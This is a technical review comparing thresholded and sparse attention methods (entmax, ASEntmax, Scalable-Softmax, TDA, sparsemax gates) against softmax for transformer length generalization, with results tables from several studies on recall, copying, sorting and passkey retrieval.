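Vasylenko and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 10 million parameters on sequences of up to 64 tokens and tested them on much longer ones. In their main task, associative recall, the model reads a list of keys and values, each two tokens long, followed by four of the keys. It must then write out the four matching values. An input of 64 tokens holds about ten pairs, and one of 65,536 tokens holds about 10,000. Three other tasks are copying, reversing and sorting a sequence. An answer counts as correct only if every token is right.

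The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Scalable-Softmax, Nakanishi's method, multiplies scores by $s \log n$, and adaptive softmax applies ASEntmax's multiplier to softmax. Both entmax columns use $\alpha = 1.5$. "ALiBi + NoPE" means that half of the heads use ALiBi and half use NoPE, and a dash marks a combination without a result.

| Task and length | Positional encoding | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | Adaptive softmax | Entmax | ASEntmax |
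|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 128 | RoPE | 3.1 | 6.2 | – | 49.4 | 66.9 |
| Recall, 4,096 | ALiBi | 77.8 | – | – | 1.1 | – |
| Recall, 4,096 | ALiBi + NoPE | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 99.6 |
| Recall, 65,536 | ALiBi + NoPE | 3.0 | 26.7 | 21.7 | 9.3 | 95.3 |
| Copying, 128 | RoPE | 2.8 | 0 | 19.9 | 34.3 | 5.3 |
| Copying, 4,096 | ALiBi + NoPE | 85.5 | 95.8 | 72.8 | 0 | 86.6 |
| Reversing, 96 | RoPE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
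| Reversing, 128 | ALiBi + NoPE | 0 | 0 | 62.4 | 86.0 | 99.8 |
| Reversing, 512 | ALiBi + NoPE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 56.7 |
| Sorting, 128 | RoPE | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Sorting, 256 | NoPE | 46.6 | 29.8 | – | 66.2 | 20.8 |
| Sorting, 256 | ALiBi + NoPE | 0 | 0 | 9.4 | 57.8 | 79.7 |
| Sorting, 512 | ALiBi + NoPE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the detailed results from the March 2026 version of the paper. Its shorter summary table lists recall at 65,536 tokens as only 76.7% for ASEntmax and 1.0% for Scalable-Softmax, figures that appear to be left over from an earlier draft. ASEntmax leads by a wide margin in both sets of results.

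For each method, Vasylenko and colleagues report the best model from runs with three random seeds and various learning rates. They also chose when to stop training by testing on longer sequences, usually eight times the training length. The figures therefore show what each method can achieve, and a typical training run could do worse.

### Failures caused by position

With RoPE, no method was reliable on these four tasks even at twice the training length. Dispersion is unlikely to be the main cause of these failures, because doubling the number of tokens raises the margin softmax needs by only about 0.7 at temperature 1. Softmax with ALiBi and NoPE also got 97.8% of recall inputs right at 64 times the training length.

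Hu and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model trained on texts of 8K tokens. With full softmax attention and RoPE, the model retrieved a hidden fact from every 8K-token text but from none of the 16K-token texts. Applying YaRN without retraining raised its accuracy at 16K to 99%. YaRN adjusts the position encoding and sharpens attention, but it sharpens attention only slightly at twice the training length, so most of the improvement probably came from the position adjustment.

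Thresholding can worsen failures caused by the position encoding. In one of Vasylenko and colleagues' simpler tasks, the model names the token two places back. Every method solved it at 4,096 tokens with ALiBi and NoPE. With RoPE, accuracy at that length was 69.0% for Scalable-Softmax, 41.1% for softmax, 31.3% for entmax and 22.1% for ASEntmax. The right token is always at a familiar distance, so tokens at unfamiliar distances probably outscore it. Softmax still gives the right token some weight, but entmax can give it none.

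ALiBi causes a different problem for entmax. Together they create hard attention windows, which rule out distant retrieval. With ALiBi in every head, softmax got 93.9% of recall inputs right at 2,048 tokens, while entmax got only 11.7%. Adding NoPE heads, which have no such window, raised entmax to 97.8%.

Some tasks are easy for every method with a suitable positional encoding. In the Flip-Flop task, the model must remember the last bit it was told to store and ignore the others. With ALiBi and NoPE, softmax was 99.4% accurate at 32,000 tokens, so thresholding could improve accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

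### Separating the threshold from the scaling

ASEntmax needed both entmax and the adaptive multiplier to reach 95.3% accuracy on recall at 65,536 tokens. Softmax alone scored 3.0%, softmax with the multiplier scored 21.7%, and entmax without the multiplier scored 9.3%. At 16,384 tokens, entmax without the multiplier did worse than softmax, scoring 66.8% against 80.2%.

Near-matches may explain why entmax needs the multiplier. Keys are two tokens long and the alphabet has 256 symbols, so a query key shares exactly one token with roughly 80 other keys in an input of 65,536 tokens. In a training input, fewer than one query in ten has such a near-match. Entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ removes a near-match only if it scores at least 2 points below the top score, and training on short inputs does little to teach the model that margin. The multiplier grows with input length, which widens whatever margin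 the model has learned.

Top-k attention, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, didn't work on this task. When it kept 16 or 32 tokens, accuracy fell to about 6% at a context length of 1,024 tokens, where softmax had 99.5%. Top-k attention limits entropy at any length, so its early failure shows that low entropy alone is not enough to keep accuracy high.

#### Copying

Scalable-Softmax did best on copying, scoring 95.8% at 4,096 tokens. Ordinary entmax failed completely by 2,048 tokens, and ASEntmax only matched softmax. Vasylenko and colleagues suggest that copying needs attention to be less sparse, which fits the negative powers of $\log n$ that ASEntmax learned on this task.

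At least one of entmax's rows of results for copying and reversing is probably a transcription error, because the same five figures (100.0, 99.0, 86.0, 28.5 and 0.2) appear in the same order for copying at 64 to 1,024 tokens and for reversing at 64 to 512 tokens. The failure on copying is still plausible, because entmax with ALiBi alone also fell from 96.6% at 256 tokens to 14.6% at 512.

#### Reversing

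Thresholded attention has its clearest advantage over softmax on the reversal task, but the sequences are too short for dispersion to explain the gap. Softmax's accuracy fell from 100% at 64 tokens to 36% at 96, although the longer sequence requires only 0.4 more margin. An answer counts as correct only if every token is right, so a small drop in per-token accuracy can cause a large drop in the score. If errors are independent, a score of 36% at 96 tokens corresponds to 98.9% per-token accuracy.

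A version of top-k that keeps half the tokens at every length scored 68.9% at 256 tokens, compared with 28.5% for entmax, even though keeping a fixed share of the context doesn't prevent dispersion. Removing the lower-scoring half evidently helps in some other way, perhaps by excluding tokens that would make individual outputs slightly wrong.

#### Sorting

All methods failed at sorting 512 tokens. At shorter lengths, the gap between softmax and entmax depended on the positional encoding. With ALiBi and NoPE together, softmax scored 0% at 128 tokens and entmax scored 99.3%, but with NoPE alone, softmax scored 97.6% and entmax 99.9%. The adaptive multiplier helped entmax with the combined encoding but hurt it with NoPE alone, lowering accuracy at 256 tokens from 66.2% to 20.8%.

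### Max retrieval without positional encoding

The max retrieval task avoids the problem of position because its items have no order. Vasylenko and colleagues used it to compare more ways of sharpening attention, again training on sets of up to 16 items.

| Method | 1,024 items | 4,096 items |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, standard scaling | 54.4 | 24.1 |
| Softmax, θ = 0.0004 | 71.4 | 43.4 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 74.7 | 44.7 |
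| Top two items only | 75.3 | 48.3 |
| Top four items only | 48.9 | 32.4 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 65.1 | 36.8 |
| Sparsemax (α = 2) | 72.0 | 44.6 |
| Entmax, α = 16 | 82.8 | 53.4 |
| ASEntmax, power 1 | 76.2 | 44.5 |
| ASEntmax, power 3 | 85.9 | 62.7 |

Training softmax at a very low temperature recovers about as much accuracy as sparsemax does. ASEntmax with a multiplier based on $\log n$ does no better than Scalable-Softmax at 4,096 items. It leads by a wide margin only when the multiplier uses $(\log n)^3$, which grows 27-fold between 16 and 4,096 items, while $\log n$ grows threefold. The comparison doesn't include softmax with the same multiplier, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from exact zeros and how much from faster scaling.

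Even the best method loses more than a third of its accuracy by 4,096 items, where the two highest priority values differ by only about 0.0002 on average.

### Gates with exact zeros up to 262,144 tokens

Forde (2026), in *Topology Hub Optimal Transport*, tested exact zeros at greater lengths, but in a different part of the network. In this design, each token exchanges information only with its nearest neighbors and 16 shared hubs. A gate divides a fixed budget among the tokens, and a token's share determines how much it can send through the hubs. Forde compared softmax gates with gates that can give a token exactly nothing beyond a small minimum.

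The models had two layers and trained on inputs of 128 tokens containing eight key-value pairs. Longer test inputs also had eight pairs, with irrelevant tokens added. The table gives the percentage of values recalled correctly, averaged over three training runs. Some models had an extra training objective, gate supervision, that helped the gate learn where to allocate its budget.

| Gate | Gate supervision | 128 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
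|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 98.3 | 84.0 | 3.5 |
| Sparsemax, older balancing procedure | Yes | 91.4 | 91.0 | 89.7 |
| Sparsemax, new balancing procedure | Yes | 98.4 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| Sparsemax, new balancing procedure | No | 98.6 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| ReLU with a learned threshold, new procedure | Yes | 99.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| ReLU with a learned threshold, new procedure | No | 97.9 | 93.5 | 80.6 |

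In the most striking contrast, 3.5% against 97.4%, the new models differ in the gate and also use a better procedure for balancing the flow between tokens and hubs. With the older procedure, sparsemax still reached 89.7%, so exact zeros account for most of the gain. However, they lowered the score at the training length, where that model was 7 points below the softmax one.

This experiment contains some of the clearest evidence of dispersion. Forde measured the share of the gate's extra budget that went to the eight relevant tokens, and under softmax it fell from 99.2% at 128 tokens to 67.3% at 8,192 and 6.6% at 262,144. A constant margin $\Delta$ over the other tokens would give a share of

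$$\frac{8}{8 + (n-8)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

With $\Delta = 7.6$, the formula gives 99%, 66% and 6%. The gate therefore seems to have kept about the same margin at every length, while the number of irrelevant tokens grew. To keep half its attention on the relevant tokens at the longest length, it would need a margin of 10.4. Forde points out that a softmax gate could also succeed if its scores were sharpened as the input grew, and suggests this as a comparison for future work.

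A model can still often answer correctly when its gate is diluted. In another design, which passes information through a fixed set of 16 slots, the relevant tokens' share under softmax fell from 96.2% to 1.4% as context grew, but accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 76.3%. Replacing softmax with sparsemax in that design lowered accuracy at the longest length to 69.8%.

Forde also built a causal version, which language models need to generate text. At 262,144 tokens, it scored 90.1% with a thresholded gate and 32.8% with a softmax gate. Both models received gate supervision only at the start of training.

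A second test hid key-value pairs in passages from Wikipedia. After training on 512 tokens, the sparsemax model answered all 128 questions correctly at 65,536 tokens, while a standard softmax transformer with RoPE answered 0.8% of them correctly. The softmax model had already fallen to 0.8% at 8,192 tokens. Forde notes that both unfamiliar positions and dispersion contributed to this failure, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of exact zeros.

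### Retrieval at eight times the training length

Vasylenko and colleagues trained language models with 420 million parameters on about 7 billion tokens, with a context length of 2,048 tokens. They tested the models on two retrieval tasks from RULER. S-NIAH-1 hides a number among repeated filler sentences, and S-NIAH-2 hides it in essays. They also measured perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a short passage.

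With ordinary RoPE, every method scored zero on both retrieval tasks at context lengths of 4,096 tokens or more. Vasylenko and colleagues also tested a version of RoPE after raising its base, which sets the rotation speeds, fiftyfold after training. The table compares this version with ALiBi and NoPE.

| Attention | Positional encoding | LAMBADA perplexity | S-NIAH-1, 16K (%) | S-NIAH-2, 8K (%) |
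|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | ALiBi + NoPE | 52.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | ALiBi + NoPE | 48.9 | 75.2 | 14.8 |
| Entmax | ALiBi + NoPE | 47.9 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| ASEntmax | ALiBi + NoPE | 41.6 | 97.4 | 25.4 |
| Softmax | RoPE, higher base | 126.3 | 75.6 | 0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | RoPE, higher base | 96.8 | 98.0 | 0.2 |
| Entmax | RoPE, higher base | 101.9 | 100.0 | 32.4 |
| ASEntmax | RoPE, higher base | 99.0 | 94.0 | 7.2 |

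With ALiBi and NoPE, ASEntmax found the number in 97.4% of texts at eight times the training length. Most of its gain over softmax seems to come from scaling, since Scalable-Softmax reached 75.2% without any exact zeros, while entmax without scaling was barely better than softmax. On the essays, ASEntmax still had the highest score at four times the training length, but it was only 25.4%.

The ranking changed with the other encoding, where ordinary entmax did best on both tasks, ahead of ASEntmax. Even softmax found three quarters of the numbers in the repeated filler. Raising the base also roughly doubled the models' perplexity on the short texts in LAMBADA. Softmax with the higher base already scored 0% on the essay task at 1,024 tokens, which is within the training length, so its 0% at 8K isn't evidence of dispersion.

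On short texts, the thresholded models were about as good as the others. With ALiBi and NoPE, ASEntmax predicted the last word correctly in 34.3% of LAMBADA passages, compared with 30.9% for softmax, and the ranking of the methods varied across five multiple-choice benchmarks. Vasylenko and colleagues report better perplexity trends for ASEntmax on long inputs. Gonçalves and colleagues likewise found in their AdaSplash-2 report that entmax models matched softmax on short contexts and made substantial gains on long ones.

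### Results for rising thresholds

Huang and colleagues compared TRA and TDA, whose thresholds rise with context length, with several other kinds of attention in a 162-million-parameter model based on GPT-2. They trained each version on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. TDA had the lowest validation loss, 3.1190 (perplexity 22.62), compared with 3.1196 (perplexity 22.64) for softmax. This difference is too small to count as an advantage, because changing TDA's threshold setting $\beta$ from 1 to 0.8 altered its loss by about eight times as much.

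Accuracy on six short multiple-choice benchmarks was just as close. The published results average 40.2% for TDA, 40.1% for softmax and ReLA, and 40.0% for TRA and entmax. TDA therefore set 99% of its weights to zero without a measurable loss on short texts.

For longer texts, Huang and colleagues rescaled RoPE and trained the models for another 500 steps. They then used four tasks from SCROLLS, a collection of long-document tests. In QMSum, SummScreenFD and GovReport, the models write summaries, which are scored with ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. In Qasper, they answer questions about research papers. All scores are out of 100.

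| Attention | Validation loss | QMSum | SummScreenFD | GovReport | Qasper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.1196 | 10.29 | 7.25 | 3.78 | 8.82 | 7.5 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 3.1369 | 11.22 | 8.47 | 2.68 | 9.70 | 8.0 |
| Differential softmax | 3.1941 | 10.57 | 8.08 | 3.08 | 11.23 | 8.2 |
| Entmax | 3.1941 | 11.52 | 10.16 | 4.24 | 11.54 | 9.4 |
| ReLA | 3.1657 | 11.20 | 9.14 | 4.42 | 10.77 | 8.9 |
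| TRA | 3.1320 | 11.18 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 11.09 | 9.3 |
| TDA | 3.1190 | 11.46 | 9.13 | 5.24 | 11.41 | 9.3 |

All four thresholded methods did better than softmax on every task. Entmax did best on three of the four tasks, even though it tied with differential softmax for the highest validation loss in the table. (Their losses match to four decimal places, so one may be a copying error.) ReLA, whose threshold stays fixed, achieved about three quarters of TRA's average gain, so a rising threshold adds fairly little here.

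The scores are very low. A summary with a ROUGE-1 score of 5 shares few words with the reference, so these differences may not reflect how well the models use long documents.

#### Finding one or more passkeys

The passkey test has clearer right and wrong answers. The model must find a number hidden in a long run of a few repeated sentences. In 100 trials at 4,000 tokens, TDA answered 15 correctly and softmax 6. The nine-point difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 17 points, but TDA was also ahead at nearly every other length from 500 tokens up. Those include lengths within the original training context of 1,024 tokens, so its advantage doesn't come only from handling longer inputs better.

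Huang and colleagues then hid two or four key-value pairs far apart in the text. The table gives the percentage retrieved.

| Context length | Softmax, two pairs | TDA, two pairs | Softmax, four pairs | TDA, four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 48 | 72 | 18 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 64 | 8 | 28 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 82 | 0 | 20 |

TDA did better in every case, which suggests that its very sparse attention can still reach several distant places. But its scores are uneven. It did better with two pairs at 4,000 tokens than at 500, and it scored 2% with four pairs at 2,000 tokens but 20% at 4,000. It also scored 82% with two pairs at a length where it found a single passkey only 15% of the time. Finding two items should be harder than finding one, so either the tests differ in some other way or the results vary greatly between prompts.

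These retrieval tests compare TDA only with softmax. Without results for TRA, ReLA or differential softmax, we can't tell whether the gain comes from the rising threshold, from having any threshold, or from subtracting a second set of weights. Huang and colleagues also tested only small models, and they caution that the results may not hold for models with billions of parameters.

### A negative result for entmax selection

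In Hu and colleagues' comparison, DashAttention, which selects blocks with entmax, lost accuracy sooner than full softmax attention. Between 8K and 64K tokens, its entropy changed by an average of 1.38 nats, about half as much as in full softmax attention. Full attention with logarithmic scaling had almost the same change, 1.31 nats, but retrieved far better, so entropy does not explain DashAttention's loss of accuracy.

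On a task with several similar facts, DashAttention scored 45% at its training length of 8K tokens, while full attention scored 99%. At 16K, they scored 18% and 92%. Exceeding the training length can't explain the gap at 8K, so DashAttention probably ranks blocks poorly, and entmax then removes blocks that the model needs. These results are evidence against choosing blocks this way, but weaker evidence against applying entmax to individual tokens, where the threshold acts on the attention scores themselves.

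### When thresholds help

Thresholds help most when a query needs only a few tokens, those tokens clearly outscore the rest, and the context is longer than in training. Forde's main test meets all three conditions, since it surrounds eight relevant pairs with tokens that are easy to reject. Within the training length, TDA and softmax had almost the same loss, and sparsemax gates did little or no better than softmax gates.

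Thresholded attention loses most of its benefit when distractors score almost as high as the correct item. Forde added distractors whose keys belonged to the same group as the correct key, in inputs of 8,192 tokens. The sparsemax model with gate supervision got 97.9% right with no such distractors, 42.1% with 16 and 9.8% with 64. Sixteen of these distractors lowered accuracy far more than a quarter of a million easy ones did. The model still did better than a random choice among the close candidates, which would be right about 6% of the time with 16 such distractors and 1.5% with 64.

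Accuracy also fell when more tokens were relevant. The same model recalled 78.1% with 16 pairs to remember in 512 tokens, and 37.7% with 32 pairs. This may be because all the pairs have to share 16 hubs, rather than because of the exact zeros. Copying provides better evidence that a threshold can be too strict, since entmax failed at it until a learned multiplier let more tokens through.

A poor positional encoding can outweigh any of these differences. *Recursive Sparse Attention* reports perplexities at a million tokens of between 54 and 415 for methods that used YaRN and between 15 and 19 for those that used DCA. Dense softmax attention with DCA still scored 82.5 at that length on a task of following a chain of variable assignments.
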